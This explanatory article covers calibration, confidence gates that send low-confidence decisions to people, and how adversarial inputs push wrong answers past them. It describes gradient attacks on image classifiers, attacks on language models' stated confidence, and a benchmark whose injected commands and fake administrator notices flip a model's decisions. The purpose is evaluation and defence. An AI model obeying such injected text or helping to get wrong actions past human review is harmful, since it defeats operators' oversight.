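# Confidence scores for automated decisions when inputs may be under attack

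## What a confidence score says and what it assumes

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a model, or a larger system built around one, attaches to its answer. Software that sorts images, screens payments or moderates posts often produces one with every answer. Operators let the system act on answers with high scores and have people review the rest.

Suppose the camera software on a vessel reports a ship ahead with confidence 0.94. The vessel can alter course by itself or call the officer of the watch. Whether 0.94 is high enough to turn without the officer depends on how the software computed the score, how often reports with that score are correct, the consequences of a needless turn, and whether anyone has tampered with the camera's input. The mathematics for the first three is mostly old and simple, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the input.

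### From logits to a confidence of 0.94

A classifier is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list. On the vessel the list might be "ship", "buoy" and "open water". The last layer of the network computes one raw number for each class, a logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

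$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the three powers of e are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 58.3, and their shares of that total are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The software outputs "ship", the class with the largest share, and reports that share as its confidence.

The shares depend only on the differences between logits (104, 101 and 100 would give the same shares), and they sum to 1 for any input, even a picture that shows none of the three things on the list. The formula doesn't take into account how often the model has been right. Roitberg, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?*, call it naive to read softmax values as probabilities of being right, because training tunes the network for accuracy and leaves the values uncalibrated. They tested networks that watch drivers through a camera in the cabin. Most clips got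 a confidence above 0.9, but the accuracy was far lower, even though the inputs were not under attack.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

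where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right.

Nobody can check that equation at every value of p with a finite test set, so the usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the answers into bins by confidence (Guo and colleagues use 15). It takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an error of 16.5%. They then divided all the logits by a single number, the temperature, fitted on held-out labelled examples, and the error fell to 1.3%. On the vessel's logits, a temperature of 2 would turn 4, 1 and 0 into 2, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in "ship" would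 drop from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing the answer. Ordinary overconfidence can therefore be corrected by fitting a single number, at least on data that resemble the held-out examples.

Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.94 is an average. Suppose nine in ten of the vessel's reports at 0.94 come in clear weather, where 98% of them are right, and one in ten comes in fog, where 58% are right. Overall, 94% are right, so the score is calibrated, but it is far too high for the reports made in fog. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) starts from this limit of calibration. The study it describes calibrated every classifier by temperature scaling before looking for confident mistakes, so that the mistakes it found would not be a by-product of poor calibration.

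### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Calibration is different from ranking right answers above wrong ones, though the two are easy to confuse. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for ranking by chance and 1 for perfect ranking.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses two imaginary stock-market models to show the difference between calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for finding mistakes (AUROC 0.5). Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives every right answer 0.6 and every wrong answer 0.4. It is terribly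 calibrated, because answers scored 0.6 are always right and answers scored 0.4 are always wrong. Its AUROC is 1, so an investor can avoid losses by ignoring every answer scored 0.4.

Repairing the calibration usually can't repair the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a correction that only stretches or squeezes the scale keeps the scores in the same order. Temperature scaling is a partial exception because it can change the order when there are more than two classes. For example, an input with logits 10, 9 and 0 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits 1.8, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.75. Dividing the logits by 2 changes these confidences to 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses their order.

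Published results differ on how much this helps. Galil and colleagues compared 523 image classifiers and report that temperature scaling consistently improved AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot tried it on three networks and found that it barely changed the ranking, by a different measure, while averaging five separately trained networks helped most. Recalibration can also make the ranking worse. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning gave the best overall calibration but lowered AUROC in most cases. Binning gives every answer in a wide band the same score, which loses the order within the band. It is safer to measure both calibration and ranking than to infer one from the other.

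### The confidence gate

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, use the term "confidence gate" for a rule that carries out decisions above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. They study language models that choose from a fixed set of answers instead of returning text. In a banking example they cite from one vendor's documentation, the service approves a transfer automatically when the confidence is above 0.9 and defers to a person when it is below 0.5.

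Coverage is the share of decisions that pass the gate. Selective risk is the share of those passing decisions that are wrong. Galil and colleagues give figures for a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Without a gate, the network is right about 95% of the time. With the threshold set so that 80% of the images pass, selective risk is about 0.5%. In a thousand images, the network makes about 50 mistakes. About 4 of them are among the 800 images that pass, and about 46 are among the 200 that a person sees. A perfect ranking would have let no mistakes through at that coverage, but this gate would satisfy most operators.

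The most accurate model is not always a good gate. In the same study, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better overall accuracy than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold raised its accuracy on the passing images above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at any coverage below 50%.

Where should the threshold stand? Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit the classic answer to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, C the cost of acting on a wrong answer and R the cost of a review. Acting on a right answer costs nothing, so acting costs (1 − p) × C on average. A review costs R either way. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

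$$(1-p)\,C < R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

Whether a confidence score is high enough to act on depends on the costs of a wrong action and of a review. If a wrong action costs 50 and a review costs 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/50, or 0.98. The vessel's score of 0.94 is too low, because turning would have an expected cost of 0.06 × 50 = 3, three times the cost of calling the officer. If a wrong turn cost only 10, the expected cost would be 0.6 and the vessel could turn by itself.

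Some mistakes can also be worse than others, so the general rule multiplies each class's probability by the loss from that mistake and adds the results. Suppose the loss is 5 for turning for a buoy and 20 for turning for open water. With probabilities of 0.047 and 0.017, the expected loss from turning is about 0.58, which is less than the loss assigned to a review.

Some operators cannot compare the two harms on a single scale (a collision and an officer's lost sleep, for example). They can instead fix a tolerable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on the expected loss, so the choice between them matters little.

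Even without an attacker, Chow's rule has a weakness, because it needs the true probability and the gate has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and reviews once the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The vessel's threshold of 0.98 leaves a margin of only two percentage points, while Guo and colleagues found typical calibration errors of 4 to 10 points before recalibration and often 1 to 2 after it. If answers scored at 0.98 are right only 93% of the time, the average loss per automatic action is 3.5 instead of 1.

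### Whose inputs the average covers

Calibration, coverage and selective risk are all averages over a population of inputs. Guo and colleagues define calibration over one joint distribution of inputs and true answers, and they state that their repair methods assume training, validation and test data from the same distribution. "Reports at 0.94 are right 94% of the time" is therefore a claim about inputs like those on which it was measured. An attacker draws from a different population, choosing inputs because the system gets them wrong.

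Confidence scores can become less reliable even without an attacker, when inputs drift away from the measured population. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on images with increasingly heavy artificial corruption, and on tissue scans from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. As the shift grew, the scores got worse at separating easy inputs from hard ones, and the classifiers became, in their words, "over-confidently wrong". An attacker can do more harm by searching for inputs that produce both a wrong answer and a high score. In Hu and colleagues' tests, almost a quarter of the attacked decisions that still passed a gate at 0.8 were wrong.

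A small share of such inputs can wipe out the savings from the gate. Suppose that decisions with scores above 0.98 are right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs, and that acting on them costs 0.5 on average, half the price of a review. If an attacker supplies about 1% of the decisions that pass the gate, and all of those are wrong, the error rate doubles to about 2% and acting is no cheaper than reviewing everything. At 5%, acting costs about three times as much as reviewing. The model remains perfectly calibrated on ordinary inputs throughout, so a test on ordinary inputs would not reveal the problem. The operator lacks an estimate of the attack likelihood, the probability that somebody altered a particular input.

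Adding attacked inputs to the calibration set gives the right figure only for those attacks in that proportion, and the attacker chooses both. Research on calibration for inputs from a possibly hostile source (Guo and colleagues mention a 2016 paper by Kuleshov and Ermon) concerns systems that keep receiving the true answers as they run, but many gates get no feedback on which of the decisions they let through were wrong.

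### Who the attacker is

A gate that holds up against one attacker may be useless against another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For confidence scores, the useful distinctions are the attacker's access, channel and goal.

A white-box attacker can read the model's internals, so he can calculate how each logit responds to each pixel and which small change moves the answer fastest. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev, in slides on the NIST work, puts a gray-box attacker between the two. Many services return the confidence score along with the answer, and a black-box attacker can use it to measure his progress. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' threat model has no weights, gradients or training data. He sends a request, reads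 the probabilities, has a language model propose new edits, and keeps whichever edit moved the probabilities furthest in his favor. He doesn't need an extreme score, because a gate acts the same way on 0.981 as on 0.999.

The channel is the route by which the attacker reaches the input. Altering pixels directly requires access to the image between the camera and the model, or a service that accepts uploaded files. A printed patch stuck to a hull or a road sign requires no computer access, but it has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light, and people can see it. An attacker can also bypass the camera with false sensor messages, for example by using a radio transmitter to broadcast the position of a ship that does not exist. Inserting text is often the easiest route, because the system is built to accept text from outsiders. Hu and colleagues give support tickets,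 posts awaiting moderation and notes on insurance claims as examples. They also describe a stronger attacker who can edit the descriptions of the answer options as well.

As for goals, the obvious one is a wrong action. The attacker may want any wrong answer, or a particular one such as "approve" for a fraudulent claim, and either way he needs it to pass the gate. Sometimes he needn't change the answer. If the model already gets his claim wrong with confidence 0.7, a person will review it, and all he has to do is push 0.7 up past the threshold. A change that moves the confidence while the model's answer stays the same is an answer-preserving attack. (Hu and colleagues use "answer-preserving" differently, for an edit that leaves the *correct* answer as it was.)

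An attacker can also flood the reviewers by lowering the confidence of right answers until they fall below the threshold. The answers are still right, so a count of errors misses the attack. Suppose a service makes a thousand decisions a day, of which 800 pass and 200 go to people. An attacker who pushes a quarter of the 800 below the threshold doubles the reviewers' work. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each review, but that assumption fails when the queue doubles, because reviewers hurry or cases wait. The operator may well lower the threshold to clear the backlog, which lets wrong answers with middling confidence pass too.

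## Why a wrong answer can carry high confidence

Tampering doesn't always leave a model unsure. If an attack left a picture somewhere between "ship" and "open water", the confidence would drop and the gate would call the officer. Early attack detectors relied on such a drop, as Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet recount in *AEGIS* (2026), but an attack designed with the detector in mind can keep the confidence high. Often the attacker doesn't need to design for this. In several of the experiments below, wrong answers had an average confidence above 0.9 although the attack had aimed only to change the answer.

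### No entry for "none of these"

The softmax uses only the gaps between logits, so its output can't show that nothing on the list fits. Suppose a gull is sitting on the vessel's lens and the network produces logits of −6, −9 and −10. All three are strongly negative, but the software still reports "ship" at 0.94, as it did for logits of 4, 1 and 0. The raw logits aren't a reliable alternative, because training usually scores the network on its softmax output alone, so their overall level may not mean anything.

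In current classifiers, the gaps between logits are typically much larger than the vessel's. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured these gaps in *ADS-C*, a study of how to stop rivals from copying a model through its outputs. On CIFAR-10, the median gap between the top two logits was 14.4, and more than half of the answers had a confidence above 0.99999. On CIFAR-100, the median gap was 5.5 and the median confidence was 0.994. A stronger, pretrained network had a median confidence of 0.9996 on a set with 200 classes, and they conclude that overconfidence depends on the quality of the model, not the number of classes. These figures come from ordinary images, so they don't directly measure the effect of attacks, but they do mean that a score of 0.999 on an attacked input would not stand out.

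The softmax's lack of a "none of these" option accounts for only part of the problem. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted a mistake whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5. With a softmax output, the network made a mistake on 98% of the images, with an average confidence of 0.93. They then gave each digit its own yes-or-no output, so that the network could reject all ten. Mistakes fell to 68%, but the average confidence on them was still 0.88. The rest of the problem has to do with how the network computes its logits.

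### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the effect of small alterations to simple addition. Take a detector with two classes, "ship" and "open water", that computes the gap s between the two logits as a weighted sum of 1,000 features. With two classes, the softmax gives "ship" a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The picture shows a ship and s is 2, so the detector answers "ship" at 0.88, which is right.

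Every weight has a size of 0.1, some positive and some negative. The attacker moves each feature by 0.05, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each move lowers s by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but all 1,000 moves push the same way. If ε is the change per feature, m the average size of a weight and n the number of features, the total shift is

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n = 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 1000 = 5$$

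The gap is now −3, and the detector outputs the wrong answer, "open water", with a confidence of 0.95, which is higher than its earlier confidence in the right answer.

Random errors of the same size would hardly matter, because most of them cancel. If each feature moved by 0.05 in a random direction, s would typically shift by about 0.16. Even a shift three times as large would leave the detector at "ship" with confidence 0.82. A test with noisy pictures would therefore give a reassuring result but reveal almost nothing about an attacker who picks the directions. The shift such an attacker can cause grows with the number of features, n, even if the change to each feature stays the same, as long as the weights don't shrink as features are added.

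Real networks are not weighted sums, but their designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. An attacker who can read the model can therefore treat it as linear around a given picture. He computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to every pixel and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

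Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the true answer. This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient calculation and no search. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it made a network misread 89.4% of the MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, another network got 87% of the attacked images wrong and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

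The formula contains no term for high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased the step size ε on an image of a single digit, the logits changed almost linearly. The network gave the wrong answer over a wide range of step sizes, and its scores became more extreme as ε grew. A step large enough to cross the boundary between two classes will often move the image well past it, into a region where the network assigns equally high confidence to the other class.

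In the same study, a shallow radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to certain reference points, did give low confidence to its wrong answers. It got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, so any sensible gate would have stopped them. It was otherwise a poor classifier. Its average confidence on clean digits was only about 61%, and the deeper variants that could resist attack didn't even fit their training data well.

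### High confidence as the attacker's goal

An attacker who knows about the gate can put the score into his objective. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the smallest change to an image that makes the network choose a particular wrong class t. Their search minimises a weighted sum of two terms, the size of the change and a penalty computed from the logits Z:

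$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

While another class leads, f is positive, and the attacker searches for changes to the input that raise the score of class t. Once t leads, f keeps falling until the lead reaches κ, then stays constant. The attacker can therefore choose the margin of the wrong answer by setting κ, with κ = 0 requiring only that the answer be wrong.

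A margin of κ guarantees a confidence score for t of at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ)), where K is the number of classes. For the vessel's three classes, a margin of 4.6 is enough to reach the threshold of 0.98, no matter how the remaining probability is split between the other two.

In the two-class example it is easy to see what the extra confidence costs the attacker:

| Confidence in the wrong answer | Change needed per feature |
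|---|---|
| just over 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.95 | 0.049 |
| 0.98 | 0.059 |
| 0.999 | 0.089 |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.999 less than doubles the change the attacker has to make, but it also means the operator needs people to handle more ordinary inputs. Real networks won't follow these numbers exactly, but near the top of the softmax's scale, each further step towards 1 always takes only a modest increase in the logit gap.

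High confidence is also useful to an attacker who can't inspect the target model. He can train his own network, attack it, and send the resulting image to the target. An image that barely fools his network may not fool a slightly different one, but an image that fools it by a wide margin is more likely to. Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from an ordinary network to one hardened against them.

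An attacker doesn't need to succeed often. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that ordinary testing treats inputs as independent of each other, whereas an attacker who finds one input that causes a mistake can send it every time. An operator who finds that only 1 in 500 attempts gets past the gate can estimate how long an attacker must search, but not what share of later actions will be wrong, since the attacker may send only the successful input from then on.

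### Near-certainty far from the training data

All of these attacks start from a real picture and stay fairly close to it. A network can also assign confidence close to 100% to inputs that resemble nothing it was trained on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for a very common family of networks, those built from ReLU units, which leave positive values alone and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region l, the logits are a linear function plus a constant, f(x) = V^l x + a^l, where the matrix V^l has one row for each class.

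The theorem assumes that none of these matrices has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x, and for any confidence level c below 1, there is a scaling factor α > 0 and a class k such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} \geq c$$

and this confidence tends to 1 as α grows.

The proof is short. Start at the origin and travel outwards through x. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the path eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, every logit changes along a straight line, and lines with different slopes move apart without limit. Suppose that two classes are only 0.1 apart at some point on the way and that the gap grows in proportion to the distance. The confidence is 0.52 at that point and 0.99995 a hundred times farther out. ("Almost every" leaves out the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.)

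The condition about identical rows is mild, and Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate it. A more important limitation is that the theorem assumes inputs can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. It comes closer to applying to a payments model that reads raw amounts, where an attacker may be able to enter a number a thousand times larger than any in the training data. A simple range check in front of the model would block such inputs.

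The effect also occurs in practice with images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until each network's confidence reached 99.9%, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. Across four datasets, confidence was still above 95% for between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images.

One partial repair for high confidence on noise is to add noise images to the training set and penalise the highest confidence the network gives anywhere near each of them. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the value for an even split among ten classes. Even when the noise was altered to raise it, confidence reached only 0.11, compared with 1.00 before the repair. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

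The repair did much less against altered photographs. Before the repair, confidence averaged 1.00 on attacked CIFAR-10 images and 0.95 on clean ones. The AUROC, here the probability that a clean image gets a higher confidence score than an attacked one, was 0.03, so a rule that treated low confidence as a sign of attack would have flagged the clean images instead. After the repair, confidence on the attacked images averaged 0.63 and the AUROC was 0.51, which means the score was no better than chance at telling the two apart. On the other datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.27 on CIFAR-100 to 0.78 on photographs of house numbers.

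The limited effect makes sense because the penalty applies around noise images, far from any photograph. An attacked CIFAR-10 image differs from a real one by at most 0.1 per pixel, and that close to real images the ordinary part of the training still rewards high confidence. Hein and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the repair helped there at all. An operator buying a model that is supposed to report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong should ask whether the vendor tested it on strange inputs or on slightly altered familiar ones, because success on the first is little evidence of success on the second.

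### What the usual remedies change

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfidence on ordinary inputs. In the two-class example, a temperature of 2 halves the gaps, which lowers the clean picture's score from 0.88 to 0.73 and the attacked picture's from 0.95 to 0.82. The wrong answer on the attacked picture still scores higher than the right answer on the clean one, and no temperature can reverse that order when there are only two classes. The order can change with more classes, but fitting the temperature on clean examples gives no reason to expect a change in the defender's favour.

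Temperature scaling makes a fixed threshold harder to reach for right and wrong answers alike. At a temperature of 2, an answer needs a gap of 7.8 instead of 3.9 to score 0.98. The operator could accept the same answers by leaving the scores unscaled and setting the threshold at 0.9996. Scaling doesn't help far from the training data either, because a gap that grows without limit still does so after division by 2. Hein and colleagues make the same point about their theorem and add that rejecting uncertain inputs won't catch these cases.

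Defensive distillation uses the temperature during training. The defender trains one network with its logits divided by a constant, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's softened probabilities instead of the original labels. This cut the success rate of the attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later attacked distilled networks with their own methods and succeeded on 100% of the images. Goodfellow describes gradient masking as a common reason for such reversals. A defence that masks gradients deprives the attacker of a useful gradient but leaves the boundary between right and wrong answers as easy to cross as before.

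Averaging several networks helps on ordinary inputs, as Rabanser and Papernot found, but older evidence suggests it offers little protection under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starting points and averaged them. An attack on the whole ensemble caused errors on 91.1% of the digits, and an attack on only one member still caused the ensemble to misclassify 87.9%. A single network had failed on 89.4%.

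Networks trained on the same data may learn similar functions and so share weaknesses. In one comparison, a simple linear classifier and a deeper network gave the same wrong answer in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment in which Liu and colleagues tested five large image classifiers. Images built to fool four of them reduced the fifth's accuracy to between 0% and 6%. High agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the input, unless the members differ in more than their starting weights.

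Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Some systems keep it on after training, run the same input many times and treat disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. Goodfellow notes that many networks in early attack research were trained with dropout, and concludes that it "does not seem to offer any adversarial robustness". That remark is about dropout in training, so it doesn't settle whether repeated runs expose an attack.

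The linear example gives a reason for doubt, though. Suppose that each run drops a random half of the 1,000 features and doubles the rest to compensate. The attack spread its effect evenly over all the features, so it still contributes about −5 in every run, give or take 0.16. The results would vary between runs about as much as they did on the clean picture, and their average would still be the wrong answer. A deep network might behave differently, and an attack concentrated on a few features would certainly show up more. Both methods also need extra computation because they require several passes for each input, as Boughdiri and colleagues point out.

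Of the remedies here, only training on attacked examples changed the answers substantially. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, it cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the remaining mistakes had an average confidence of 81.4%, so a gate with a moderate threshold would still have passed many of them. Goodfellow later reported that attacks using more computation could break this early version of the method. When two models make equally many mistakes, he recommends choosing the one with lower confidence on them, which is sound advice for anyone building a gate. However, the comparison has to use attacked inputs, because confidence on ordinary mistakes may be a poor guide.

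### When a language model states its confidence

Many language-model services return only text, so operators ask for a confidence score as part of the answer, for example "answer A, 80%". The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of the text, so the number needn't match the model's internal probabilities. An attacker who can edit the text of a request can also try to influence the number.

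Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, studied how stable a model's stated confidence is under attack. They used 200 examples from each of three sets: medical questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and questions that require several steps of reasoning. They asked the models for their confidence in four ways: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, with a separate figure for each step, and as an average over several sampled answers. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller runs on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are old by late 2026, so the exact percentages may not carry over to newer ones.

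Their most worrying result for a gate came from attacks that weren't designed to affect confidence. They took sentences that other researchers had altered to cause wrong classifications, and compared the stated confidence before and after the alteration. Accuracy fell, but confidence dropped by 5% at most. In another test, they deleted words from the questions, starting with the most important. Even with most of a question gone, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level, while more and more answers changed. Stated confidence that changes so little can't be tracking the evidence very closely.

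They then attacked the stated confidence itself. A black-box attacker can remove each word in turn, note how much the confidence changes, and replace or misspell the words that change it most. Confidence fell on under 5% to 85% of the questions, depending on the model and how it was asked. Where it fell, the average drop was about 20 percentage points.

On GPT-4o, the two attacks lowered confidence on 38% and 47% of the questions, by 11 to 12 points. They targeted only the confidence, but they also changed 13% and 25% of the answers that had been right. In the score's favour, the largest drops tended to occur where the answer also changed. But averaged over all questions, confidence fell by only 5 to 7 points, which would leave many of the changed answers above a typical threshold.

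A second method searched for a string of words that would lower the model's confidence on any question when added to the end of the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. It started from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty and repeatedly recombined the most effective strings. On Llama-3-8B, the resulting strings lowered average confidence by 10 points overall and by almost 30 in the worst case, while random words from the same list had almost no effect. On GPT-3.5, they lowered confidence by less than 2 points, though a variant written in more natural language lowered it by about 7.

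The standard defences gave little protection. Rephrasing the prompt, or combining the answers to randomly altered versions of it, often changed the stated confidence on harmless prompts too, sometimes by tens of points. Filters that look for unnatural or suspicious text missed most of the attacked prompts.

All of these attacks lower the model's confidence, which sends work to reviewers. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to pass needs to raise it, which Obadinma and Zhu did not test. They expect less room to do so because the models already state high confidence most of the time. But they also found that phrases asking a model to change how it expresses confidence caused very large shifts. An insurance claimant could write such a phrase in the notes on his claim. If the model treats it as an instruction, he can ask for a high score in plain language, without gradients, search or knowledge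 of the model.

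## Measuring a confidence gate under attack

An operator who runs a gate can measure its weakness with two audits. One attacks decisions the model gets right and counts the wrong actions that still pass the gate. The other measures how far an attacker can move the confidence without changing the model's answer. Each audit catches failures the other misses, because the first leaves out answers that were wrong before the attack and the second leaves out answers that the attack changes.

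### Setting up a fair count of wrong actions

The simplest way to count wrong actions is to attack a set of test questions and count the answers that change, but this count can be inaccurate for three reasons. The attacker's edit may have changed which answer is right, as when it adds a relevant fact to a support ticket. The model may have been wrong before the attack. Language-model services also sometimes return different answers to identical requests, so a few answers would have changed anyway. JevAdvBench, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, has a check for each of these problems.

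It contains 862 questions from 71 scenarios, such as sorting support tickets and moderating posts. The main target is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Depending on the question, Jev picks one of several options, picks a level on a scale, or gives the probability that a statement is true. Only the first two come with a separate confidence score.

The twelve attack methods fall into four families. The first rewords the input. The second adds text that favours a wrong answer without telling the model to choose it, such as irrelevant background, someone's opinion or a flawed argument. The third inserts commands. The fourth reorders the options or the evidence, or adds options that nearly match the right one. For most methods, a second language model proposes up to 24 edits at a time and uses Jev's responses to write the next batch. The search ends when the decision is wrong by a margin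 of 0.1 or the attacker reaches the request limit, which ranges from 64 to 1,024 per question.

To exclude mistakes that the attack didn't cause, Hu and colleagues sent every question to Jev twice before the search and counted attacks only on those it got right both times. In the final test, they sent the original and the altered version three times each. An attack succeeded if Jev answered at least two of the three altered requests wrong and at least two of the three originals right. Of the 2,388 calls with unaltered questions in that test, 4 got a wrong answer. This 0.17% is the noise floor, the error rate to expect without an attack.

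The hardest check is whether the right answer is still the same after the edit. Language models reviewed the 7,802 candidate variants, with stricter criteria for any that had fooled a model, and kept 5,586 (72%). The review had the largest effect on the method that adds near-miss options. It lowered that method's success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%, because many of the added options were correct.

The review is also the part of the benchmark that most needs independent checking. Hu and colleagues compared its verdicts with labels that another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave to 52 successful variants. Agreement was between 65% and 75%, depending on the stage of the review. That is only modestly better than chance, and they had already used the same labels to tune the review's instructions. Counting every removed variant as a failed attack lowers the overall success rate from 46.3% to 32.3%,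 but it can't correct for invalid variants that the review kept. An operator who copies this audit should have people check a sample of the successful attacks.

The reference answers also call for caution, because 586 of the 862 are Jev's own, taken from questions it answered consistently over ten runs. Three language-model agents answered the questions blind and agreed with 584 of the 591 reference answers that originally came from Jev. Five of the seven disputed answers were wrong, and Hu and colleagues corrected them. Most of the reference answers are therefore probably right, though the agents may make some of the same mistakes as Jev. Jev's 92.9% accuracy on unaltered questions probably overstates how well it does relative to other models. The attack results depend less on the reference answers, because they measure how often an attack changes an answer that Jev otherwise gives consistently.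 An operator who has past decisions that people have reviewed can avoid the problem by using those as the reference answers.

### What passed Jev's gate

The attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. At least one attack method worked on 91.5% of the questions Jev had answered correctly. Hu and colleagues tested the gate only on questions with options or levels, and only on those Jev had answered correctly with confidence of at least 0.8 every time it saw them unaltered. When they sent these questions again without an attack, 99.4% of the answers passed and none was wrong. Under attack, coverage fell to 58.7% and selective risk rose to 23.5%, so 13.8% of attacked requests (the product of the two) ended in a wrong automatic action.

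| Attack | Correct decisions flipped | Coverage at 0.8 | Selective risk | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore the task | 92.0% | 42.1% | 98.1% | 41.3% |
| Notice posing as an administrator | 86.1% | 32.1% | 95.7% | 30.7% |
| Flawed argument | 77.2% | 33.3% | 81.6% | 27.2% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 41.5% | 56.3% | 23.4% |
| Somebody's opinion | 57.5% | 37.2% | 41.0% | 15.3% |
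| Character edits | 24.1% | 72.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Reordered options | 2.4% | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| All twelve methods | 46.3% | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% |

The 13.8% is an average over methods, but an attacker can choose the most effective one. If he inserts a command to ignore the task, about 41% of his requests end in a wrong action. If a filter removed such commands, he could still use a flawed argument, which contains no instruction and succeeds 27% of the time. A search for typical command phrases matched only 17 of the 536 flawed arguments in the count, and the rest were just as effective. An operator should report the result for the most effective method alongside the average.

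At a threshold of 0.99, coverage was 37.7% and selective risk was 7.9%, so about 3% of attacked requests ended in a wrong action. This test started with questions that had passed the 0.99 threshold before the attack. With the earlier costs of 50 for a wrong action and 1 for a review, an attacked request costs an average of 7.3 at the lower threshold and 2.1 at 0.99. Having a person review every attacked request would cost only 1 per request, but the operator doesn't know which requests are attacked.

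A determined attacker could probably do better against the gate than these figures suggest. The search stopped once the answer was wrong by a modest margin, even if the confidence was still below the 0.8 threshold. An attacker who wants an action carried out would keep searching until the confidence passed 0.8.

Including the search in an operator's test also affects how many flips the test finds. On a sample of 465 pairs of question and method, the attacking model's first proposed edit flipped 13.1% of the decisions, while the full search flipped 43.2%. An audit that replays a fixed list of attack texts would have missed more than two thirds of these flips. Half of the successful searches took 24 requests or fewer, but character edits took a median of 578.

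### Acting wrongly or not acting at all

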